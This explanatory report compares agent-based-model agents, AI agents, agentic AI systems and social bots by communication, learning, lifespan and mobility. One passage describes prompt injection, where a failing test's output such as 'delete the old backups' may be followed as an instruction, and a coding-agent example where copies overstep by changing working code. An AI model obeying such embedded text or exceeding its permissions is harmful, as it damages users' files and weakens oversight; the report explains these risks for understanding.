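# How agents in agent-based models, AI agents, agentic AI systems and social bots differ in communication, learning, lifespan and mobility

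## What are the four kinds of agent, and why compare them by these properties?

In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information about an environment and acts on that environment to pursue a goal. Social scientists use the word for the simulated people in their computer models, software companies use it for assistants that write code or book travel, and people who study online propaganda use it for automated accounts on social media. A statement such as "agents learn from experience" may therefore be true of some of these programs and false of others, so readers have to work out which kind the writer means.

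Four kinds come up most often. They are easiest to tell apart by what they act on:

- An ABM agent is one simulated individual inside an agent-based model (ABM), a computer simulation in which many such individuals follow rules. A simulated household that moves house when it has too few similar neighbours is an example. It acts only on the simulation.
- An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model is usually a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A coding agent that finds and repairs a fault in someone's program is an example, and it acts on that person's files and online services.
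- An agentic AI system is several AI agents that divide a task and coordinate, though many writers use "agentic AI" for any AI agent at all. One agent might plan a piece of software while others write its parts and another tests them. What they act on is the shared task.
- A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. It might post earthquake warnings, or repost everything a certain politician writes. It acts on an online audience.

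The technology inside an agent is a poor guide to its kind, because a language model can now drive any of the four. Onggo, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Empowered Data-Driven Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, describe a simulation of migration in Burkina Faso in which a machine-learning model trained on a survey of 3,500 households guides the decisions of 4,449 simulated people to leave or stay. These are still ABM agents, because they act only within the simulation.

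### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known agent-based model at the end of the 1960s, and it doesn't need a computer. *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out how preferences about neighbours might sort a population by race. Later work cites the journal version, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971). Schelling wanted to see how much separation individual choices alone could produce, so he left aside organised discrimination and differences in income. He did not think those two causes mattered less, and allowed that individual choice might rank only third.

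In the simplest version, Schelling used a column of random digits to arrange 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line. Each symbol stands for a person whose neighbourhood is the four nearest people on each side. A star stays if at least four of those eight neighbours are stars. Otherwise, it moves to a place where that condition holds, and zeros follow the same rule. Schelling pointed out that anyone can run this by hand in about five minutes. The size of the neighbourhood also matters. If people counted only their two next-door neighbours, about a quarter of them would start out surrounded by the other group, since each neighbour belongs to the other group about half the time (½ × ½ = ¼).

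On a square grid, each cell touches eight others. Suppose that in each step an agent moves if the share of its neighbours that are similar to it is below 0.7, a stricter threshold than the half that Schelling used on the line. An agent with 5 similar neighbours out of 8 has a share of 5/8 = 0.625, so it moves. An agent with 6 has a share of 6/8 = 0.75, so it stays.

Now suppose these two agents were neighbours from the same group, so the one that left was among the six similar neighbours of the one that stayed. While the vacated cell is empty, the agent that stayed has 5 similar neighbours out of 7, or about 0.71, which is still enough. But if an agent from the other group takes the cell, the share falls to 5/8 and the agent that stayed must also move. As Onggo and colleagues note, every relocation changes the count in both the old and new neighbourhoods, and the effect can spread far across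 the grid.

The population can end up in large separate blocks even though every agent would accept a mixed neighbourhood. On a grid, this can happen when agents require only about a third of their neighbours to be similar to them. This is the textbook case of emergence, meaning a pattern in a group that no member's rules or instructions specify. Schelling also warned that an observer who sees only the final pattern usually cannot infer what the individuals wanted.

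### The AI agent's loop, and teams of AI agents

An AI agent also runs in a loop. Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a program keeps failing one of its tests. The language model starts with its context, the text available to it at that moment, which includes the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. From this it produces text that names an action, such as opening a file. The model can only produce text, so an ordinary program around it carries out the action and adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and names the next action, perhaps changing a line and rerunning the test. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another action, or when the surrounding program reaches a limit on time or cost.

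von Csefalvay (2025), in *Between the motion and the act*, an essay by a modeller of infectious disease, puts the same thing in a sentence: such agents take in prompts, process context, and act by generating text, running code or calling APIs (the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another). *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a paper on language models in social science, compares the cycle to "observe, orient, decide, act", a scheme from the American military strategist John Boyd, and finds echoes of agent-based modelling in it.

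Like an AI agent, Schelling's agent observes (it counts its neighbours), decides (it compares the share who are like itself with a threshold) and acts (it moves), and its next count depends on what it did. But its whole decision rule fits in one sentence that anyone can check. A language model's choice comes from its weights, the very many numbers set by training, and nobody can read the rule from them in the same way. Their actions also differ in consequence, because a Schelling agent moves only within a simulation, where a bad move does no harm, whereas a coding agent can delete a real person's file by mistake.

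Several AI agents working on one task resemble an agent-based model in that both consist of many agents that affect one another, but their purposes differ. *Agent-Based Models and Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 review by Jebraoui and Nemiche, traces multi-agent systems to research on distributed artificial intelligence in the 1970s, particularly Carl Hewitt's "actors", self-contained units of computation that pass messages to each other. Agents in a multi-agent system interact to get a job done together, whereas an agent-based model lets its builder study what the interactions produce. On this account, agentic AI systems belong with multi-agent systems, although language models came decades later. A system of four coding agents has failed if they overwrite each other's work, but a modeller learns something when Schelling's agents end up in segregated blocks.

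### What counts as a social bot

Researchers don't agree on what a social bot is. Ng's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (2026), collects eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024 and six more from companies and US government agencies. Many require only automation. Several also require the account to imitate a human, one requires it to hide that it is artificial, and another is little more than the phrase "malicious automated agents". Some include accounts that a person controls part of the time.

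Ng groups the elements of these definitions under three headings. The user is the account itself, which is automated and may mimic a person. The content is what the account creates or passes on. The interactions are its communication with other accounts and the relationships it forms with them, for instance by following them. The definitions don't include malice. That seems right, because requiring malice would exclude the earthquake-warning bots, and an analyst would have to know the operator's intentions before calling any account a bot.

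Estimates of how common bots are depend on the software used to detect them. Ng (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, put the average at about 20% of users across seven world events, using data on more than 200 million users. Such estimates are more reliable for the total share of bots than for whether any one account is a bot. When BotBuster, one of the detectors in Ng's thesis, was tested, it correctly flagged 13.0% of the accounts as bots and wrongly flagged another 13.3%, so about half of the accounts it flagged were human. It also missed bots that made up 12.3% of the accounts. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, the share it flagged, 26.3%, was close to the actual share of bots, 25.3%.

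### How one word came to cover all of them

The oldest branch goes back to cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes its state according to the states of its neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann used them to look for machines that could reproduce themselves. The most famous example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces the later history. Researchers had simulated social behaviour on computers since the 1950s, but complexity science, a field that took shape around the mid-1980s, was the first to treat agent-based modelling as a general way to derive the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of individuals. A prominent example is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. Its agents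 roam a 50-by-50 grid looking for sugar, and with a few more abilities they produce trade, borders and segregation.

Meanwhile, computer scientists were using "agent" for programs that did tasks on real machines. One from the 1990s, Sumpy, moved around a Unix file system, compressing and backing up files, and paused when the machine was busy. Julia, from the same period, chatted with players in online text games. Language-model agents also do tasks on real machines, but their abilities are far more general. Social scientists use language models too. Holme and Tsvetkova write that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began to replace the human subjects in their favourite experiments with chatbots.

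von Csefalvay argues from this shared vocabulary that simulating and acting are two points on one spectrum. In the essay's example, a swarm of simulated agents keeps exploring what could go wrong in a supply chain, and when it finds a weak shipping route it alerts an AI agent that can do something about it. Nothing prevents anyone from building that. But the example needs two kinds of agent and a link between them, and the simulation affects a real ship only once the AI agent has acted. It makes a good case for connecting ABM agents to AI agents and a weaker one for treating them as the same thing.

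### Where the properties come from

By the mid-1990s, the word "agent" was already hard to use. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use and found no agreement on what an agent was or how it differed from any other program. Their recurring test case was a payroll program, which nobody wants to call an agent but which was hard to exclude under several of the definitions.

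Franklin and Graesser proposed their own definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The agent pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't qualify, because paying the staff does not normally change its next input and because it stops after every run. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a drawback of having a definition. An AI agent also qualifies, because the result of each action comes back into its context. A very simple social bot may not. An account that posts the weather every hour and ignores replies has no effect on the weather, so it is closer to the payroll program than to the thermostat.

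The definition lets in a great deal, as its authors knew, and they added a list of nine properties for sorting what it lets in. Every agent has four of them by definition: it is reactive (it responds in good time to changes around it), autonomous, goal-oriented, and temporally continuous, which means that it is a continuously running process. The other five are optional:

- communicative: it communicates with other agents, perhaps including people
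- learning: it changes its behaviour on the basis of previous experience
- mobile: it can transport itself from one machine to another
- flexible: its actions do not follow a script
- character: it has a believable personality and emotional state

Communication, learning and mobility come from the optional group. Lifespan is adapted from temporal continuity. Every agent has temporal continuity by definition, so this report compares how long it lasts. A simulated household may exist for a few seconds, while an account may have been posting for ten years. The report leaves out flexibility and character because they distinguish agents less than they did in 1996, now that any program with a language model can produce unscripted replies in a convincing personality.

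There is also a practical reason to choose these properties, because they affect what a person can do about an agent that misbehaves. That person needs to know whom the agent can reach, what would have to be erased to undo its learning, whether it will still be running tomorrow, and where to look for it. Franklin and Graesser mentioned in passing that a human can usually shut an agent down, but not always, and that a user might be unable to call back a mobile agent on the internet.

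A second list comes from the simulation side. In 1992 Kathleen Carley, Jesper Kjaer-Hansen, Allen Newell and Michael Prietula described artificial agents that had to find items in a warehouse to fill incoming orders, a job that required them to coordinate and communicate. They built the agents on Soar, Newell's general-purpose model of the mind. Along with the agents came a list of what a simulated person needs, and Carley and Newell expanded on the subject in a 1994 paper, "The nature of the social agent". As Holme and Tsvetkova reproduce the list, such an agent must:

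- perceive its surroundings, handle objects and move itself to different locations
- remember places, people and tasks
- cope with incomplete instructions
- break a task into parts and coordinate the parts that fall to it
- ask and answer questions, give and take orders, and talk to one individual or to a group
- have models of other agents and of the organisation it belongs to

The researchers said they had managed everything except the models of other agents and of the organisation.

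Both lists include communication and movement. The warehouse list has memory roughly where Franklin and Graesser have learning, since an agent has to store whatever it learns. The warehouse list leaves out lifespan, perhaps because a simulated warehouse worker lasts exactly as long as the experiment, so there was no reason to include it.

The lists define mobility differently, which affects the comparison considerably. For Franklin and Graesser, a mobile agent moves itself from one computer to another. For Carley and colleagues, movement means going to a different place in the warehouse. Jebraoui and Nemiche, who keep the 1990s properties, widen "mobile" to cover any change of physical or virtual position within the agent's environment. Schelling's agents, which do little except move, are mobile by this wider definition but not by Franklin and Graesser's.

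### A published comparison of all four

Ng's thesis contains a table that sets ABM agents, AI agents, agentic AI and social bots side by side. Carley chaired the thesis committee, so there is a personal link between the warehouse of 1992 and the table of 2026. The table has more than a dozen rows, among them autonomy, embodiment and interaction with humans. These are its entries for the four properties, shortened and partly reworded:

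| | ABM agents | AI agents | Agentic AI | Social bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Numbers, in many cases binary | Prompts that mix code with ordinary language | Same as for AI agents | Ordinary human language |
| Learning | None, or some (being told, Bayesian updating, regression) | Mostly told, through labelled data | From experience; Bayesian updating | None if scripted; otherwise supervised or reinforcement learning |
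| Lifespan | As long as the virtual experiment needs | Often persistent | Long-lived, with maintenance | Up to the operator; the platform can end it early |
| Mobility | None | Virtual navigation in code | Physical (robots, drones) | None, though the network's reach extends its influence |

Bayesian updating means revising a probability as evidence comes in. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples paired with the right answers, and in reinforcement learning, it adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives.

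The table summarises one researcher's reading, with references for some entries, and reports no measurements. Its column on social bots is closest to Ng's own research. Some of the other columns need correcting or at least a footnote. For example, the entry on how AI agents learn, "labelled data", fits the recommender systems that Ng also counts as AI agents better than it fits a language model, which is trained mostly on unlabelled text.

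The entry "none" for the mobility of ABM agents is correct if mobility means leaving the simulation or changing computers. It may also reflect Ng's example of this kind of agent, the Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off in place and only the patterns they form move across the grid. Schelling's households and the sugar-gathering agents of Sugarscape do move, so their entry should be "within the simulation".

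The column on agentic AI has a bigger problem, because Ng takes the term to mean embodied AI and uses robots as the example. That is why only this column lists a physical body and physical movement. The table's entries on the lifespan and mobility of agentic AI may fit robots, but they don't cover agents that share a task purely in software, such as a team of coding agents, which have no body and don't move through physical space.

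## Is agentic AI different from an AI agent?

Ng's use of "agentic AI" for robots is unusual. Writers who distinguish the term from "AI agent" more often mean that an AI agent works alone and agentic AI is several agents working together. Others use the two terms interchangeably, and some researchers think the newer term is unnecessary.

### The case for a distinction

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, describe an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to complete a bounded task, such as sorting email or finding a time when five people can meet. They describe agentic AI as a group of specialised agents that split a larger goal into parts, share them out and keep a common memory of the work. The agents' roles can change along the way.

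They illustrate the difference with a house. A smart thermostat keeps the temperature its owner has set and may learn when the house is usually empty, but it controls only heating and cooling. In the agentic version, separate agents monitor the weather, the family's schedule, energy prices and security. When the weather agent forecasts a heatwave, the energy agent cools the house early with solar power, before electricity reaches its peak price.

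The paper compares the two in a series of tables. These are the rows that concern coordination and continuity over time, slightly reworded:

| | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple agents | No | Essential |
| Collaboration | Works independently | Agents share information and cooperate |
| Coordination | Isolated task execution | Hierarchical or decentralised |
| Orchestration | No | Yes, implicit or explicit |
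| Flow of information | Input → tool → output | Input → agent 1 → agent 2 → … → output |
| Continuity over time | Short, within a task | Persists across the stages of a workflow |
| Memory | Optional | Shared memory of events and tasks |

Orchestration means assigning the subtasks, tracking which ones depend on others, and combining the results. Often another agent does this. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, a virtual chief executive assigns the work and combines the results.

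Anyone who can see how a system is built can check the rows on the number of agents and the flow of information. The rows on continuity and memory are less reliable, because a single agent can keep notes in a file for months and a team of agents may run for two minutes and save nothing. Sapkota and colleagues drew their basic comparison from a study of frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev, so it shows which features designers tended to combine, but not that those features have to go together.

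Some of the paper's examples also don't fit its distinction between AI agents and agentic AI. One table lists single-step planning for AI agents, yet a leading example of an AI agent is Anthropic's Claude operating a computer, which can take many steps. The paper also treats AutoGPT, a program from 2023, as an AI agent, although it breaks goals into subtasks, which is supposed to be the key to agentic AI. MetaGPT is presented first as a way to build AI agents and later as a model of agentic AI, with agents playing a company's executives and engineers.

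### The case against

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is a new label for things AI researchers had already defined by the mid-1990s. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described an intelligent agent as a computing system situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. A language model with tools fits that description. Several such models working together form a multi-agent system, a subject that has had its own conferences and journals for decades.

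In IBM's version of the smart home example, agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances all serve the homeowner's goal of saving energy. Botti considers this an ordinary multi-agent control system, of a kind that researchers have studied thoroughly.

Botti worries that developers who don't know the older work will repeat its mistakes. That work includes designs for single agents, such as the belief-desire-intention architecture, which adapts the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. The program stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (states it could try to bring about) and intentions (the desires it has committed to). In each cycle it updates its beliefs, generates options, filters them into intentions and acts. It drops an intention only when the goal has been reached, has become impossible or has been replaced by a more important one. This lets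 it react to changes without constantly replanning everything.

Other parts of the field deal with groups of agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began issuing standards in 1996 so that agents from different developers could exchange messages, and researchers worked out auctions and voting procedures for dividing up tasks. Botti describes a sales team of AI agents in which one finds potential customers, another writes the emails and a third schedules calls. Coordinating them is a scheduling and resource-allocation problem, for which algorithms already exist. Botti's suggestion to use these algorithms is sensible, but Botti reports no test of whether they make a team of language-model agents work better.

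Botti does grant that a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out, whereas an older belief-desire-intention agent could choose only from a fixed library of plans. Developers have also produced agent-building tools much faster than in earlier decades.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Botti keeps Sapkota and colleagues' distinction between one agent and several, but calls the second a multi-agent system instead of agentic AI. Sapkota and colleagues also trace agentic AI back to multi-agent systems. The papers still disagree about whether a team of language-model agents is a new kind of system. Botti's argument that it is not is stronger, because the feature Botti accepts as new, the language model's flexibility, is already present in a single agent.

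### What official bodies mean by the terms

Official bodies have taken up "agentic AI" anyway, without agreeing on what it covers. One of the more systematic attempts is the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper of February 2026 that compares existing definitions. The OECD's own summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes the two terms as closely related but not interchangeable:

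- An AI agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them "with a degree of autonomy". It pursues specific goals, uses tools where it needs them and adjusts when circumstances change.
- Agentic AI "generally refers to" systems of several coordinated agents that can break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods, with minimal human supervision.

The second definition combines at least four conditions: the number of agents, the complexity of the objective, the length of time and the amount of supervision. A system can easily meet some but not others.

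In August 2026, the digital innovation laboratory of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, published the survey *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026). Darous finds no universally accepted definition of the term but thinks that institutions generally treat agentic AI as a multi-agent system run by language models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses the term in a similar way, for the coordination of multiple agents. Inria (2026), France's national research institute for computer science, also lists orchestrated collaboration between agents among the main characteristics that definitions of agentic AI share. But CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, gives "AI agent" and "agentic AI" the same definition and recommends using "agentic AI" for both.

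The agreement looks weaker still outside France. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies "agentic AI" to a language model connected to tools, memory or other software, and uses a separate term, "multi-agent systems", for several agents combined. It has also seen companies call chatbots with no external tools "AI agents". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, writes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agentic AI system contains "one or more agents". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes only that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, and that the relation between the terms is still evolving.

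Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, survey eleven such frameworks and reject the EDPS's definition. In their view, a single system that has tools and pursues goals on its own is already agentic AI. They worry that rules written for the more elaborate systems would exempt single agents, which can do harm through the same tools. That would be a serious gap in a law that used the EDPS's definition, but the EU's AI Act doesn't use the term "agentic AI". The Commission applies the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models to AI agents without giving them a separate category.

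### A coding agent and three copies of itself

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program that has 300 tests. It writes instructions for three copies of itself, and the software running the agent starts three more runs of the same language model, each with a separate context that contains little beyond those instructions. Each copy runs 100 tests, investigates the failures and sends back a report. The original agent reads the reports and decides what to fix. Botti describes this arrangement of a planner and the executors that report to it as a common design and compares it to the hierarchies of older multi-agent systems.

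Whether this is agentic AI depends on whose definition one uses:

- For the ICO, the AEPD and Osmond and Jego, the coding agent was agentic AI before it started any copies.
- For the EDPS, it becomes agentic AI when it starts to coordinate the copies. The usage that the Commission mentions gives the same result.
- By the OECD's wording, it has the several coordinated agents, but ten minutes of testing is hardly an extended period.
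- By Sapkota and colleagues' taxonomy, it has an orchestrator and subtasks but lacks the specialists. They have in mind agents with different functions, such as one that retrieves documents and another that summarises them, and these three do the same job.

The requirement for specialists is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. The original agent could give its copies different roles by changing only one sentence in each copy's instructions, telling one to concentrate on security and another on speed.

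The copies are agents because each one decides what to examine next. Programmers can also split tests between three parallel processes with an ordinary command, but those processes make no choices, so they are not agents.

Starting the copies changes how the system behaves. The tests may take about a third of the time, but each copy has only the information the original put in its instructions. If the original found earlier that one test fails only because the test machine lacks a password, but left this out, a copy might "repair" working code. Two copies that edit the same file can also undo each other's changes.

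A wrong report can also mislead the original agent, which hasn't seen the test results. Nugteren, in a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, cites Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI on the danger that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others when agents interact. Three reports that agree are also weaker evidence than they look, since copies with the same weights are likely to make the same mistakes.

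Oversight changes less. If the copies have the same permissions as the original, the four agents together can reach the same files and services as one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic compliance task is to list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than to classify its architecture. For the coding agent, the provider would add the messages between the original and its copies, but the list would otherwise stay much the same. The user would have four logs to check instead of one, and would need a way to stop all four runs together.

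Giving the copies access to the live version of the program would matter far more, but so would giving the original agent that access. The AEPD warns that interactions between the parts of such a system can multiply its vulnerabilities. Those parts include databases and outside services, so a single agent with many connections already has that problem.

### Counting agents and measuring autonomy

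Someone with access to the logs can tell one agent from several by counting the runs that had their own context and chose their own actions, and by reading the messages that passed between them. The OECD's definition of an AI agent relies on a "degree of autonomy", which is harder to establish, and its definition of agentic AI uses "minimal human supervision", which is no more exact.

One way to measure autonomy is by what the user still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice that can be separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The OECD's working paper contains a similar scale, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade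 press. From the lowest of its four levels to the highest, the system only makes recommendations, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts without any human involvement.

On either scale, adding copies doesn't necessarily make the coding agent more autonomous. If the user has to approve every change to the code, including changes the copies propose, the four agents have no more autonomy than the original did. If the copies need only the original agent's consent, the user now observes their changes instead of approving them. A single agent that works all night without asking anyone has more autonomy than a closely supervised team.

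Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They instead distinguish programs that run in a loop with tools from programs that produce a single output. They are right that this distinction matters more than the power of the model, since even the most advanced model cannot alter a database if it only writes text. But they also call a small, older model "highly agentic" when it runs in a loop and can write to a database, which sounds like a matter of degree. Their distinction also doesn't separate a coding agent that asks before it deletes a file from one that never asks, a difference that would matter to the owner of the files.

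A measure of autonomy would also help regulators apply the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy can be decisive in determining whether it poses systemic risk, and providers of models that do have additional duties.

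## How does each kind of agent communicate?

A household in Schelling's model sends no messages, and its neighbours can see only which group it belongs to. At the other extreme, a social bot that runs on a language model can argue with a stranger about taxes. As agents' communication gets closer to ordinary language, they can tell each other more, and it becomes harder for anyone else to check what they communicated.

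### Neighbours and marks

Agents in agent-based models mostly communicate by having attributes that other agents can read. At each step, the simulation gives an agent some facts about its neighbours, such as their group, their wealth or whether they are infected, and the agent applies its rule to those facts. An agent can't hide or misreport facts about itself unless the modeller has written a rule for that.

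Agents in agent-based models can also communicate through the environment. In the ant colonies that Alexis Drogoul and Jacques Ferber simulated in the early 1990s, a hungry larva gives off a signal that spreads through the nest and weakens with distance. A worker that senses the signal can follow it and feed the larva, which then stops signaling. The colony divides up the work even though the larva doesn't address a specific ant and no ant gives orders. Similarly, a real ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent, and the trail fades once the food runs out.

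A mark like this can reach agents the sender has never met, and it still works after the sender has gone. But it is a clumsy way to ask a question, and any passing agent can read it. Software agents can use the same method. For example, several coding agents might share a file of jobs, and each would write its name beside a job before starting so that the others leave it alone.

### Messages as a formula

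Messages to particular agents need more machinery. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, describe a simulated social network with three functions, which run in a cycle:

- messages seen = r(messages sent to the agent). This is the platform, which filters and ranks what each account sees and may add advertisements.
- next state = u(present state, messages sent and received). This is how the agent changes in response to a conversation.
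- next messages = b(next state). This is what the agent then writes, and to whom.

Suppose an agent's state is its support for a new tax, measured from 0 to 1 and currently 0.4. Two other agents send it messages that express support of 0.6 and 0.8. If u moves the agent halfway towards the average of the messages it reads, its support becomes 0.4 + ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.55. If the platform shows it only the second message, its support becomes 0.4 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6. The platform's ranking has changed the agent's opinion even though the senders' messages are the same.

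With a language model, the state can be the full record of messages involving the account, and the model acts as b by writing the next message. Münker and colleagues tested how well a small model, with about 3 billion weights, could do this for real users of X. They scored its replies with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. Its English replies scored 0.019 when the model had only seen examples in its prompt and 0.239 after further training on real replies. Its German replies scored 0.005 and 0.021.

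Low scores don't prove that a simulation failed, since two people can make the same point in different words. Current models are also far more capable than those tested. The gap between the languages is more informative, though it may come partly from the amount of data, since the unfiltered data had 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones. A simulation that imitates English speakers fairly well may imitate German speakers badly, which supports the paper's advice to publish such scores alongside any finding from simulated users.

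### KQML and FIPA-ACL

A message alone often doesn't show what its sender wants. "Test 140 fails" could be a report, a complaint or a hint that somebody should fix it. People can usually tell from the situation, but the programs of the early 1990s could not.

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, gave every message a type, such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents' agent communication language (FIPA-ACL), builds on speech-act theory, a philosophical theory that treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as promising or ordering. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) calls FIPA-ACL the first organised effort to standardise communication across the field.

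A FIPA-ACL message has separate fields for its type, sender, receiver and content. Common types include request, inform and propose, and each type limits which replies make sense. An agent that receives a request can agree or refuse. If it agrees, it later informs the sender of the result or reports a failure. A monitoring program can therefore follow the conversation without interpreting the content, for example to list unanswered requests.

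FIPA also defined the message types by what the sender believes. Roughly, an agent should send "inform" only if it believes the content and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on it. The receiver can't check what the sender believes, so the label doesn't guarantee sincerity. To exchange a request, two agents also needed a shared formal vocabulary for its subject, which somebody had to write beforehand.

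### MCP and A2A

Language models have removed much of that work because they can read a plain description of something unfamiliar. Two well-known protocols rely on this ability.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The agent's language model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

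Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a "card", a short file that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The receiver can then open a task, and both agents can follow its status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The receiver decides how to do the work and needn't reveal its tools or memory.

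Suppose the coding agent with 300 tests wants to hand over tests 101 to 200. In each style, the handover might look like this:

| Style | What the coding agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the environment | Adds "tests 101–200, unclaimed" to a shared list | Another agent writes its name beside the line, and later the results |
| FIPA-ACL | Sends a message of type "request" to a named tester, with the content run(tests, 101, 200) | "Agree" or "refuse", then "inform" with the results, or "failure" |
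| MCP | Calls a tool named run_tests, with first = 101 and last = 200 | The tool's output or an error |
| A2A | Writes to a testing agent: "Please run tests 101 to 200 and find out why any of them fail. Skip 140, which needs a password this machine doesn't have." | A task marked as working, perhaps a question, then a written report |

The warning about test 140 illustrates an advantage of free text. The designers of a formal vocabulary for testing might not have thought of missing passwords, and the coding agent then couldn't have mentioned one. In free text, the agent can add any exception or reason it thinks the tester will need.

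Free text also makes the handover harder to check. An ordinary program can confirm that 101 and 200 are valid test numbers and that the coding agent has permission to run them. It can't easily confirm that a paragraph contains no other requests, and the tester might read "find out why any of them fail" as permission to change the code. The reply is also hard to check, because "nearly everything passes" could mean three failures or thirteen.

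Language models also have a security problem, because they receive both data and instructions as text in their context. A program written for FIPA-ACL can store the content of an "inform" message as data and do nothing more with it. But if a failing test prints "delete the old backups", a language model may follow it as an instruction. Labelling the text as a test result helps only to the extent that the label affects the model's response.

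Sander and colleagues classified nine current open-source protocols and found that every agent-to-agent protocol among them combined structured data with free text. Two of the nine let agents negotiate a message format while running. Developers therefore do not have to agree on a format in advance, but an outside monitor has to work out the new one.

Sander and colleagues see short-term pressure to merge the jobs that MCP and A2A do separately. In the long term, they expect several protocols in layers, much as the internet has, rather than a single winner, because a protocol can't be best at everything at once. One that handles every kind of message tends to cost more to run or to be harder for a new agent to adopt.

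### How social bots differ from people

People may not know they are talking to a social bot unless a law or platform makes it identify itself. Ng cites research in which security students who tried to pick out the bots did about as well as guessing.

Ng and Carley compared bots and people using about 5 billion tweets from 2018 to 2021 about events ranging from elections and the coronavirus pandemic to two superhero films. Bots posted more often than people and tended to repost what others had written, whereas people were more likely to reply or to quote a post with a comment. A bot can repost with one simple command, but a sensible reply requires some understanding of the conversation, which few bots had at the time.

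Bots also kept more closely to a role. They were less likely than people to give an identity in their profile, such as "man", "fan" or "conservative" (21.4% compared with 27.0%), but the bots that did were more likely to talk about it. Among accounts with a family identity, the average share of family words was 0.19 for bots and 0.04 for people. In *The dual personas of social media bots*, Ng and Carley (2025) distinguish fifteen types of bot, some by what they post and others by how they behave.

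The bots interacted mostly with humans. On average, 9.66% of the accounts a bot interacted with were bots, compared with 7.31% for a human. Bots made up about 20% of all accounts, so both figures are lower than random contact would produce.

Ng also mapped the contacts of the most active accounts in the data on Asian elections. The bots formed stars, in which many accounts at the edge repeat a few in the middle, while the people formed trees, in which a message passes from one person to their contacts and then to the contacts' contacts. The maps show only a few very busy accounts, so they may not describe the typical bot. Ng reasonably suggests using stars for disaster warnings, because every account passes on the original wording. The paper also reports that bots' networks are denser (more of the possible links exist), but the difference is given as 8.33% in the text and about tenfold in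 the table, so its size is unclear.

Some of these differences may come from the method used to identify bots. A detection program called BotHunter had labelled the accounts, and such programs rely on features of accounts and their posts. An account that posts constantly and never replies may therefore be more likely to be labelled a bot.

Newer social bots, such as CommentRobot on the Chinese platform Weibo, do reply to people. CommentRobot uses a language model to write public comments under their posts. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), posts it commented on got more engagement from their authors' peers, but users did not post more overall.

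### Networks of bots with language models

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) tested whether a language model could produce a believable network of bots. They invented a song contest with a controversial winner named Oliver. They wrote 169 characters by hand, including fans, critics and news organisations, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini generate more. In total, 45,745 accounts produced 77,037 posts. The model wrote the text, but a rule from agent-based modelling determined who interacted with whom, making interactions more likely between accounts in the same community or with the same message.

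Ng and Carley compared the posts with those of the real bots and people in the Twitter data:

| Average per post | Real bots | People | Language-model bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| Positive words | 2.88 | 3.10 | 0.003 |
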